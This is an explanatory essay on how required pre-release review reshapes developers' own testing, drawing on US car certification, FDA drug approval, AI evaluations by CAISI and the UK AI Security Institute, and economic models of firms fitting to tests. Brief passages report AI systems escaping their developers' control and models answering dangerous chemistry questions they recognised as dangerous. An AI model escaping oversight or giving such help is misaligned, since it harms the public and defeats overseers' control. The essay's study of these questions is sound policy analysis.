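# How required review before release changes developers' own testing

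## What review before release asks of a developer

Governments forbid the sale of many products until an outside body has assessed them. These products include new medicines, many medical devices, cars in Europe, and generative AI services offered to the public in China. Such an assessment is a *required review*, and it is also an *approval* if the reviewer can refuse release. The firms under review also do a lot of their own testing, safety and quality work, both before and after release. This work is their *internal testing*.

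Suppose such a firm employs twenty testers and has a launch date in mind. Until now it has decided for itself what they test and when they have tested enough. Then a new law requires an outside reviewer to approve the product before launch. The firm may hire more testers, since failing the review now means losing months of sales. It may also cut back on testing wherever it expects the reviewer to test anyway. Or it may move its existing testers to whatever the reviewer will examine and test everything else less. Each response is sensible, and a firm can combine them. The public cannot easily tell them apart, because in each case it sees a product that passed review.

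### How much the reviewer sees

Which response is likely depends in part on how much the reviewer sees before release. At one extreme is *self-certification*, where the reviewer sees nothing before release. The maker declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority checks only after sale. New cars in the United States are the standard example. Ordinary car models do not need approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the manufacturer certifies that the car complies with every applicable federal safety standard, and the law requires it to take "reasonable care" in doing so. The manufacturer must also tell NHTSA who it is and what it makes, but it has until 30 days after production starts.

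NHTSA checks cars after they go on sale. It buys new cars from dealers, so that it gets what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test them. A failure sets off an investigation that can end in a recall. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, a statement by the agency's compliance office, describes this programme as a strong incentive for makers to keep up their own quality control. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, goes further and claims that makers build their cars to exceed the standards by a wide margin because they fear fines, lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Both bodies have an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible, because a maker that cannot know which of its cars the agency will buy has a reason to make all of them meet the standards.

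Notification, or filing, is one step along the scale. Before a company sells a new face cream in the European Union, it must enter the product in an EU database and have a safety assessment on file. No official has to approve the entry, and nobody has to read the assessment until an inspector asks for it. Some filing schemes elsewhere add a waiting period in which the authority can object, which makes filing more like approval.

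In the United States, the company developing a new prescription drug designs the clinical trials, pays for them and submits the results to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency reads everything submitted and can refuse the drug, but it runs none of the main trials. Much of this system's present form comes from a law of 1962. The agency reviews the company's own testing, so the company cannot leave a trial for the agency to run, and the agency's questions influence which trials the company runs.

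In the most involved form of review, the reviewer tests the product itself. European countries can require a vaccine maker to send samples of each batch to an official laboratory before selling any of that batch. Two government bodies do comparable work on AI models under voluntary arrangements. The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the government renamed in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its task as evaluating models under voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The British body, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the science ministry. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, while the American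 centre has $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test that one of these bodies runs on a model before the public can use it. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over a version with reduced or removed *safeguards*, the measures, such as trained refusals and classifiers that block requests, that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Testing that version measures what the model can do when nothing holds it back, so the firm still has to test whether the safeguards hold in the version customers get, unless the evaluator does this. The British institute does study safeguards.

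The scale covers only what the reviewer sees, not how much power it has. The Food and Drug Administration runs no trials but can block a drug, while CAISI runs its own tests under voluntary agreements. Hands-on testing also doesn't make a reviewer independent of the firm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that when outsiders assess an AI developer using non-public information, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the top level it can rule out material deception. The paper places the best current practice at the first level and considers the top two not yet feasible.

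### Five uses of a tester's time

The work a firm does in response to a review can be divided into five kinds. Only part of that work is looking for faults, so "more testing" is too coarse a description of it.

A developer facing review before release has to find and repair the faults that the reviewer looks for, and also find all the other faults. For an AI developer that deals with CAISI, helping with a cyber attack is a fault of the first kind. Giving false medical information and writing buggy code, two failures that Brundage and colleagues mention, are probably of the second kind. Which kind a fault belongs to depends on what the reviewer currently looks for, and has little to do with how many people the fault would hurt.

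Developers must also write reports, dossiers and answers to the reviewer's questions. This work has some value for safety, since an engineer who must write down why a component is safe will sometimes discover that it isn't. But it takes time away from running tests.

*Fitting to the test*, the fourth kind, is work that improves the result of the official test without improving the product in use to the same degree. Firms can do this because a reviewer has to test something specific and, in fairness to them, has reason to announce what it will test. NHTSA publishes step-by-step procedures for its laboratories, and its compliance office suggests that makers use them as a guide, preferably with more stringent tests. It also warns that running only the published tests doesn't guarantee compliance, because a procedure may be less strict than the standard behind it. In a December 2020 notice, NHTSA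 (2020) added that the official test conditions apply to the agency's own testing, and that a maker can certify a car without designing it so that the agency can test it under those conditions. The maker's legal duty is to meet the standard, and the agency uses the test to check whether it has. A firm whose release depends on passing one particular test has much less reason to distinguish between passing the test and meeting the standard.

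With AI models, a version of this problem can arise without anyone intending it. A model learns from vast amounts of text, and if that text includes a test's questions, the model may do well on them and worse on new questions of the same sort. Engineers call this overfitting. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, gave overfitting as a reason for governments to have their own. The reasoning is sound, though Fenkell has a product to promote. That product, DualChem, is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale kept away from the models. According to Scale, earlier tests relied on openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it and found that even when a model recognised a question as potentially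 dangerous, it answered in most scenarios. The result shows how a model could refuse every blunt request in an official test and still help a user who asks more naturally, but it doesn't show that any developer had trained for the older tests.

A test can also fail in a simpler way, by checking only the final result. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods checked whether the final booking was correct. An agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way, and a firm preparing for such a test would have no reason to look for that mistake.

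Monitoring after release, the fifth kind, means following up complaints, accidents and misuse, and repairing or recalling the product. Self-certification relies heavily on it. An American carmaker that learns of a safety defect must notify owners and provide a remedy, usually for free. A review that ends at release gives a firm no extra reason to do this work and may take people away from it.

A hypothetical example shows why the division matters. A firm with twenty testers has about 1,000 tester-weeks a year, and it hires four more people after the new law.

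| Use of time (tester-weeks a year, invented figures) | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults the reviewer looks for | 250 | 350 |
| Finding other faults | 450 | 300 |
| Producing documents | 50 | 250 |
| Fitting to the test | 0 | 150 |
| Monitoring after release | 250 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The firm can truthfully say that it has raised its testing effort by a fifth. But it now spends 650 weeks looking for faults before release, down from 700, and its search for faults outside the review has shrunk by a third. Whether the public is safer depends on which faults do the most harm, which the total testing effort doesn't measure.

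### Observing a change and explaining it

No firm routinely publishes a table like this one, so researchers rely on partial evidence. Spending would be the most direct measure, but firms rarely publish testing budgets, and company accounts tend to include testing under research and development. Outsiders have particularly little information about AI. Brundage and colleagues write that how developers build, evaluate and safeguard their leading systems remains largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers. Staff numbers are sometimes easier to get, for instance from job advertisements, but a "safety" post may involve either looking for faults or filling in forms.

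For drugs, the number of patients in a trial is a good measure because a larger trial can detect rarer harms, but it covers only what the trial set out to examine. The time between finishing a product and launching it is easy to observe but hard to interpret, since six months in a regulator's queue is not six months of testing. The gap between test results and results in use, such as a car's fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road, comes closest to exposing work of the fourth kind. But the size of the gap doesn't show how many hours went into producing it, and as the overfitting problem shows, a gap can open without anyone trying to create one.

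The number of faults a reviewer finds is an ambiguous measure of how well a developer tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Developers may test too little, or the institute's staff, some of whom come from the intelligence agencies, may be unusually good at finding gaps that a diligent developer would miss.

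Even an accurate measurement of a change in firms' behaviour doesn't show what caused it. New rules often follow a disaster, which would have changed firms' behaviour even without a rule. Managers take fright, customers ask questions, and lawyers point to the firm's *liability*, its duty to pay for harm that its product causes after release. The American drug law of 1962, for example, came after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. A simple comparison of the years before and after a law therefore includes the disaster's effect in its estimate of the law's effect. It can also understate the law's effect, because firms that see a law coming start to adapt early, so some of the effect falls in the "before" years.

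The usual remedy is to compare these firms with similar ones that went through the same disaster but were not covered by the law. If testing staff grow by 20 per cent at the firms under the law and by 15 per cent at the others, the law accounts for roughly 5 percentage points, provided that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. This assumption often fails, for example when firms outside the law expect it to reach them next and prepare for it, which makes the law's effect look too small.

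There is hardly any comparison group for developers of the most advanced AI models, because they are few, sell in the same markets, and read about the same incidents. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By early November, the Associated Press reported, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. If they enlarge their testing teams in 2027, the possible causes will include the incidents, the pact, the prospect of a binding law, and the American government's interventions in June 2026 over two new models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

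## Why a required review can raise, replace or redirect a firm's testing

Because clean comparisons are rare, this section works out what a firm would do if it followed only its own interest. A model with two risks and a few invented numbers can produce more testing, less testing, or a shift in testing from one risk to the other.

### Two risks and 100 hours

A firm has 100 hours to test a product before launch. The product may have a fault of type R, which an outside reviewer looks for. It may also have a fault of type U, which nobody outside the firm looks for before release. Before any testing, each fault is present with probability 0.4. Each hour of testing for a fault reduces the probability that it remains by about 2 per cent, so after t hours that probability is 0.4 × e^(−t/50). Fifty hours reduce it from 0.4 to about 0.15.

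A fault that reaches customers costs the firm L in lawsuits, recalls and lost sales, and L is 10 for both types of fault. Without a review, the firm has no reason to favour either type, so it spends 50 hours testing for each. Each fault then survives with probability 0.147, so the firm releases an average of 0.294 faults per product.

Now a reviewer checks for R faults before release and catches one, if it is there, with probability d = 0.8. The firm repairs the fault, but the delay to its launch costs it D. An R fault that survives the firm's own testing therefore costs it, on average,

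w = (1 − d)L + dD.

A U fault still costs L. The firm does best when its last hour on R saves as much as its last hour on U, since otherwise it could gain by moving an hour across. With r hours on R and u hours on U, this means w × e^(−r/50) = L × e^(−u/50), or

r − u = 50 × ln(w/L),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

If delay harms the firm a lot, with D = 30, then w = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26, and the firm spends about 74 hours on R and 26 on U. This is *displacement*, where the firm moves effort from an unreviewed risk to a reviewed one. If delay harms the firm little, with D = 5, then w = 6, and the firm spends about 37 hours on R and 63 on U. This is *substitution*, where the firm tests less for R because the reviewer tests for it.

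| | No review | Cheap delay (D = 5) | Expensive delay (D = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on R | 50 | 37 | 74 |
| Hours on U | 50 | 63 | 26 |
| R faults released | 0.147 | 0.038 | 0.018 |
| U faults released | 0.147 | 0.114 | 0.237 |
| All faults released | 0.294 | 0.152 | 0.256 |

The firm that relies on the reviewer releases the safer product. Its own testing misses more R faults, but the reviewer catches four out of five of them, and the firm spends the hours it saves on U faults, which nobody else would catch. The firm that fears delay nearly eliminates R faults but lets U faults rise by about 60 per cent. Its product is still safer than it was without a review, but only because the reviewer catches such a large share of the remaining R faults. If the firm had kept to 50 hours on each risk, it would have released 0.177 faults. Moving its testers lost two-thirds of the reduction in faults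 that the review would have brought.

The firm adds hours to R if D is larger than L, meaning that it would lose more from being caught with the fault than from releasing it. It removes hours from R if D is smaller. The reviewer's skill affects only the size of the change.

If D is above about 42, the firm neglects U so badly that it releases more faults in total than it would without review. These totals count all faults as equally harmful. If a U fault does one and a half times as much harm to the public as an R fault, the review already leaves the public worse off at D = 30.

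Economists call this a multitask problem. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants a worker to do several things, some of which are hard to measure. They assumed that the worker's burden depends only on the total attention given to all the tasks. A bonus for one task then draws attention away from the others, and the harder those are to measure, the weaker the case for the bonus. Sometimes a fixed wage is best. Their main example is a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out the teaching of curiosity and creative thinking. In a required review, the cost of delay acts like the bonus, so a regulator that cannot check U has a reason to keep that cost moderate.

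Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. By the same logic, a firm would displace less testing if it gave its unreviewed risks to a separate team with a protected budget. In the worked model, though, the firm wouldn't choose to do this, because it saves money by moving the hours.

### When the firm can hire

Displacement in this model comes from the fixed 100 hours. If the firm could instead buy any number of hours at a constant price, the two risks would no longer compete for testers. The following figures assume a price at which the firm would again buy 50 hours for each risk if there were no review. With D = 30, it buys about 98 hours for R, still buys 50 for U, and releases 0.158 faults. With D = 5, it buys only about 24 hours for R, still buys 50 for U, and releases 0.196 faults.

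The product is now safer when delay is expensive, which reverses the earlier ranking. When the firm substitutes the review for some of its own testing, the product is still safer than it would be without a review, but the firm no longer spends the hours it saves on R on testing U. Instead, it cuts its total testing by a quarter and keeps the money.

Real firms fall somewhere in between. A company with a year before launch can hire people or pay contractors, but one with three weeks probably can't, especially if it needs rare skills, such as knowing which answers about a pathogen would be dangerous. So displacement should be worse where the right testers are scarce and launches are rushed.

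The model also gives both risks the same L. In practice a fault may hurt the public badly but cost the firm little, and the firm will then neglect it with or without a review. Some older evidence suggests that AI companies' safety efforts are uneven. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39 per cent concerned better ways of training models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. None dealt specifically with the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other. Delaney and colleagues considered how each line of research might benefit the companies through reputation, regulatory compliance and usefulness, and expected incentives to stay weak in three areas, including these interactions.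 Published research is a poor guide to internal testing, and much has changed since 2024. But a law that required review of only the popular topics would reinforce an existing imbalance.

### Paying for a better result

So far the firm has had no influence over d, the reviewer's chance of catching an R fault. Whether it would want d to be higher or lower again depends on D and L. With D = 5 the firm would rather the reviewer caught a fault than release the product with it, so it has good reason to help the reviewer look, but with D = 30 it would rather the reviewer missed the fault.

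Suppose the firm in the expensive-delay case can spend 10 of its 100 hours studying the reviewer's methods and adjusting the product to them. This removes no faults, but it cuts the reviewer's chance of catching an R fault from 0.8 to 0.4. The firm divides the other 90 hours into about 60 for R and 30 for U. The firm gains, because its expected costs from faults and delays fall from 4.75 to 4.36. But R faults reaching customers rise fourfold, from 0.018 to 0.073, and total released faults rise to 0.291, almost as many as without a review.

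The reviewer would have trouble noticing this, because the share of examined products in which it finds a fault has fallen from 7.3 to 4.8 per cent. An official who judged the scheme by that rate would conclude that products had improved.

This is fitting to the test in its purest form, since none of the 10 hours improves the product. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a 1989 case in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to statewide test questions to improve her own rating. Defeat devices, the software some carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests, are another example. Most fitting is legal and less pure, and some of it finds real faults, so the numbers above are closer to a worst case.

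When the reviewer instead relies on the firm's own trials, as with new drugs, the firm has to decide how much evidence to collect. Economists have analysed this decision as a problem of persuasion. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting studied a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does and chooses what to submit for approval. The regulator's mistakes then depend partly on which products firms submit. In *Research and the Approval Process* (2019), Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani modelled a firm that gathers costly evidence step by step to persuade an evaluator.

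Suppose a firm and a reviewer both start out thinking that a drug is as likely to be good as bad. A good drug passes any given trial with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4, so each pass doubles the odds that the drug is good. If the reviewer wants to be 90 per cent sure, three passes in a row are just too few, at 89 per cent, and four are enough. A firm that would have sold the drug at even odds without testing it now runs at least four trials, but if the first four all pass, approval gives it no reason to run a fifth.

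If the reviewer demands 99 per cent, the firm needs seven straight passes, or more trials if the drug fails one. Even a good drug passes seven in a row only about one time in five. Some firms will pay for the extra trials and others will drop the drug, so beyond some point a stricter standard can reduce testing. Henry and Ottaviani also consider who should have the power to decide, and conclude that society does best by leaving the decision to the firm if research is costly enough.

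The example also assumes that the firm must report its failures. If it could hide them, it would keep running trials until it had four passes to show, and those passes would be much weaker evidence. When a reviewer relies on the firm's own evidence, the review doesn't replace the firm's testing, but the firm could still tailor its work to the test.

### What lawsuits add

In the two-risk model, the firm looks for U faults only because of L. If approval also protects the firm in court, so that L falls from 10 to 5 for both risks while D stays at 30, the firm spends about 90 of its 100 hours on R and releases 0.342 faults, more than it did without review. If lawmakers instead double L to 20, the firm shifts testing toward U, the risk that the reviewer ignores. It then spends about 58 hours on R and 42 on U, and releases 0.199 faults. The economist Parker Rogers has found signs that liability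 affects safety among American makers of medical devices.

Liability also has weaknesses, and Steven Shavell wrote the standard analysis of how it fits with regulation. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he recommends combining the two in most situations. He gives his full reasoning in the working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983).

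Firms in Shavell's model differ in how much harm an accident would do. Each firm knows its own figure, while the regulator knows only the distribution across firms. Under liability alone, a firm takes too little care if it might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay the full damages. For example, a firm with assets of 40 might be able to cause harm of 100 and have a 50 per cent chance of being sued for it. The firm would pay at most 40 if sued, which averages 20 per accident, so it acts as if the harm were 20.

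Regulation doesn't depend on lawsuits or on the firm's wealth. But since the regulator can't tell firms apart, it has to set one standard for all of them, and the best single standard suits a firm of average risk. Low-risk firms then take too much care, and high-risk firms take too little.

When a regulatory standard is combined with liability, each firm takes whichever level of care is higher, the standard or the level that fear of lawsuits would produce. Liability leads many of the more dangerous firms to go beyond the standard, so the regulator can relax it for everybody else. But if firms are poor enough or lawsuits rare enough, nobody goes beyond the standard and liability adds nothing. If every victim sues and every firm can pay, regulation is unnecessary.

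Shavell also considered a regulator that knows something about the danger that the firms don't. Firms that underestimate the danger take too little care even under strong liability, and a standard can correct this. In a companion article from the same year, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell added administrative costs to the factors for choosing between liability and regulation.

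Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson argued in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) that uncertainty about how much care a court would consider enough can lead firms to take too much or too little. Safety regulation in advance can correct part of this error.

None of this contradicts the worked model, because Shavell's assumptions exclude the problems that model describes. A firm in his model takes only one kind of care, so it has no second risk to neglect. The regulator sets a minimum but doesn't find or repair faults, so the firm can't rely on it to do so. Under these assumptions, regulation can never make a firm take less care. Shavell's argument for combining liability with regulation is persuasive, but his conclusion that regulation does no harm doesn't apply to a reviewer that tests only one of two risks.

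### Models of AI regulation

Most formal work on AI regulation deals with several companies, because one company often builds a general-purpose AI model and others adapt it for customers. Substitution can then happen between companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a builder and a specialist who share a product's revenue. The builder first chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist may then make it safer. Revenue rises with the safety of the final product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

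In the paper's worked case without regulation, the builder and the specialist split the revenue equally and each contribute 0.25 to safety, so the final product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Suppose the regulator then requires only the specialist to reach at least 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. The builder can now contribute nothing to safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference and will still earn a small profit. The builder's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, and the product's safety level falls to 0.49.

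A loss of 0.01 is trivial, but with an equal split any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, and one near the bottom of that range reduces its safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives each company a share, some weak minimum backfires in this way. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire.

Regulating both companies can help everyone. If the builder must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles, and under an equal split each company's profit rises to 0.25. An informal agreement wouldn't have achieved this, because once the builder has invested, the specialist gains by adding less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

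Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, looks at a similar supply chain and finds no backfiring. One provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of safety accidents, and both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. The firms top up the provider's work to a fixed target. If the target is 100 units, each firm adds 70 when the provider supplies 30, 40 when it supplies 60, and nothing when it supplies 120. Up to the target, the provider's work fully replaces the firms' work, but the total never falls when the provider does more. A legal minimum on the final product raises safety if it exceeds the firms' target and otherwise has no effect. A minimum on the provider doesn't reduce total safety either, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

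Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's simple cost formula and its lack of an explicit model of competition and bargaining. The cost formula looks more important than bargaining, which can hardly be the main reason because Laufer and colleagues prove their result for every split of the revenue. In their model, an unregulated specialist adds the same amount whatever it receives, so a builder that skimps lowers the quality of the final product and loses revenue. The legal minimum removes this penalty because the specialist then has to fill the gap. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms fill the gap even without a minimum, so a weak one gives the provider no new reason to skimp. Which description fits AI better depends on whether companies that adapt a model work harder on safety when they receive a worse one, which is an empirical question. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact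 errors, excluding catastrophic risks, and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) deals with approval more directly. In its model, a single developer has a product of uncertain danger and is more optimistic about it than the public is. The developer can release the product to everyone immediately, or try it on a limited group first, which the paper calls beta testing, and then decide whether to release it more widely. The paper's real-world example is Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

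Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes works perfectly if the developer shares the public's beliefs about the risks. If it is too optimistic, it expects a small bill and releases too readily. The regulator could instead charge in advance for the harm the regulator expects. This can produce the right final decision on release but not the right size of trial, because the best charge depends on the developer's beliefs, and the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. In the model, the ideal policy when the danger is uncertain enough is to limit the first release to a trial, then approve or refuse wider release based on the results. This still works when the developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Guerreiro and colleagues, in agreement with Shavell, think that liability does well if disagreement about the risks is small, the developer knows much more than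 the regulator, and courts can enforce damages.

Required testing here is unusual in that the regulator sets a maximum number of users for the trial. Developers use the full allowance because they would have preferred a wider release. The rule therefore limits how many users are exposed, but it doesn't make developers test harder before the first user arrives. The analysis also assumes that trial results are public and honest, and that the regulator decides on everything that matters. This leaves the developer with no unreviewed risk to neglect and no way to tailor its product to the trial. Approval looks ideal largely because of these assumptions.

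The recommendation was different in an earlier version of the paper. Guerreiro and colleagues found there that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, and they favoured combining mandatory testing with liability for the harm that the AI causes. This combination came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap, even if developers could not pay for all the harm.

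## Drug approval in the United States since 1962

American drug companies have worked under required review since 1938, so there is a long record of what firms do when their sales depend on it. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killing about 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to prove a drug safe before selling it across state lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013). Companies sent their evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and if the agency did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect automatically, according to FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments*. The FDA could extend the wait to 180 days or refuse the drug, but because it had to act to stop a sale, the process was closer to filing with a waiting period than to today's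 approval process.

The 1962 amendments required a company to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug and to prove that the drug worked. In the FDA's summary, the proof had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies by qualified experts. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who take something else, often a dummy pill. A company now also had to submit its testing plan for review before trying a drug on people, and the agency could change or stop the trial. After release, the company had to report serious side effects. Congress also told the FDA to review the effectiveness of the drugs it had cleared on safety alone between 1938 and 1962.

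The thalidomide disaster got the law passed, but the effectiveness rule came out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding since 1959 on costly new drugs of doubtful value. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for experimental use.

### Phases, endpoints and the size of a trial

In 1963 the FDA issued rules that divide human testing into three phases. In phase 1 a company gives the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn what doses they tolerate. In phase 2 it gives the drug to up to a few hundred patients to find a suitable dose and look for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients and supplies most of the evidence for approval. Costs rise steeply from one phase to the next, so the end of each phase is a natural point to drop a weak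 drug.

Before a phase 3 trial starts, the company names its *primary endpoint*, the result that decides whether the trial has succeeded, such as survival after two years or a change in blood pressure. Otherwise the company could measure twenty things and report the best one. By convention, the trial succeeds if the difference between the groups is *statistically significant*, meaning that a difference at least as large would appear in fewer than 5 per cent of trials if the drug had no effect. Half of these chance differences would favour the drug, so a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing. For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials, which reduces the chance to 1 in 1,600. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial with supporting evidence.

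These conventions largely determine how many patients a company recruits. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, a trial with two equal groups needs about

n = 16 × (s/e)²

patients in each group. Here e is the effect that the company expects, and s is the standard deviation of the endpoint, a measure of how much patients differ from each other. If a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points and s is 15 points, n is 144. If the drug lowers it by only 2.5 points, n is 576.

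A trial of 144 patients per group can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure and still miss a serious harm. If the drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among the 144 treated patients is about 13 per cent. The FDA therefore follows a 1994 international guideline that calls for about 1,500 people to have taken a drug meant for long-term use against conditions that don't threaten life. With 1,500 people the chance rises to 78 per cent, though a single case might look like bad luck. Most companies would test far fewer patients if they only had to meet the effectiveness standard, so the FDA's separate demand for more patients strongly influences how hard they look for rare harms.

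### Fewer drugs or more testing

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody has sold before) a year in the United States in 1951–62, and 16.1 a year in 1963–70. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how many there would have been without the 1962 law. He fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962, relating the number of new drugs to the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already introduced. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall of about 25 a year to the law. He estimated that the law's net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases, after weighing the lost benefits of useful drugs that never appeared against the money saved on useless ones. He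 left the law's effects on safety to a separate study.

The equation fits the earlier years well, but the shortfall also includes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made this their main criticism in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors, the easy discoveries of the 1950s might have run out, and better methods of detecting toxic effects had made testing more expensive. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that companies would have investigated fewer risky drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years".

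Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison. British companies had access to the same science and had seen the harm from thalidomide more directly, but Britain didn't require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

| New drugs discovered and introduced per $1 million of research spending (1963 dollars) | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | 5.9-fold |
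| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | 2.8-fold |

If American productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as British productivity did, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug (5.9 / 2.8 = 2.1). The fuller statistical models in Grabowski and colleagues give a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total rise in cost. They consider this estimate cautious because Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and British companies had to meet American rules to sell in America, both of which make the comparison understate the law's effect. But the British series has only two years of data from before the law, so any estimate from it is fragile.

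The cost per new drug can rise because companies test each candidate more or because more candidates fail. Grabowski and colleagues cite estimates that development costs per new drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972. They also cite evidence that about one in three drugs that entered human trials in the 1950s reached the market, and later fewer than one in ten. Companies therefore went from needing about three candidates for each success to needing more than ten, which alone would more than triple the cost per success. The remaining factor of about three would come from higher spending on each candidate, including inflation. This split is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it suggests that testing per candidate and failures both increased. Total research spending also rose severalfold while the number of new drugs fell, which is hard to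 reconcile with companies leaving the testing to the FDA.

Some of the drugs that disappeared after the 1962 law were not worth having. Peltzman used experts' ratings to argue that few new drugs had been ineffective either before or after the law, and Grabowski and colleagues put the share implied by his data at under 10 per cent. But when the FDA reviewed older drugs, it found that about 1,050 of the roughly 3,400 products it had dealt with by 1984 were ineffective. Both results can be right, because Peltzman's figure concerns new active ingredients, while the FDA also judged combinations of old ones. Launches of combinations and duplicates fell from about 298 a year to 94, so the law probably removed many ineffective combinations while also discouraging some useful new ingredients.

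### Planning trials with the FDA

A company rarely begins an expensive phase 3 trial without knowing what the FDA thinks of it. It can request an *end-of-phase-2 meeting* and send the agency its results so far, its plans for phase 3 and a list of questions. They then discuss which patients to include, which dose to use, what to compare the drug with and what the primary endpoint should be. The advice usually isn't binding, but a company that ignores it takes a large financial risk.

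Companies can also ask for a *special protocol assessment*, which Congress wrote into law in 1997. The company submits the full plan of a trial, and the FDA aims to answer within 45 days. If the company and the FDA agree in writing that the design could support approval, the agency can't later reject it unless an important scientific issue has come up since the trial began. The agreement covers only the design, so the drug still has to do well in the trial.

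Amarin, which makes a purified fish-oil drug, had an agreement of this kind for a trial that measured triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The trial succeeded in showing that the drug lowered them, but the FDA withdrew the agreement in October 2013 because other drugs had lowered triglycerides in trials without reducing heart attacks. The agreed measure had turned out to be a poor guide to whether patients would benefit. A second Amarin trial, with about 8,200 patients, found fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking the drug, and in 2019 the FDA approved it for reducing that risk.

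Planning of this kind moves a company's testing towards whatever the reviewer will check. This does no harm when the reviewer has picked the right question, and it can spare patients a trial that could never have answered it. But once the agency has accepted a plan, the company has little reason to test an extra dose or include a group of frail patients that the agency did not request, since either could produce an awkward result.

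### What companies still got wrong

Even with all this advice available, companies often submit applications that the FDA turns down. Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, and their co-workers at the agency went through its letters and reviews for all 302 new active ingredients that met their criteria and that companies first submitted between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt. Of the 151 failures, 71 later won approval, with a median delay of 435 days. The most common scientific problems, apart from safety, were these:

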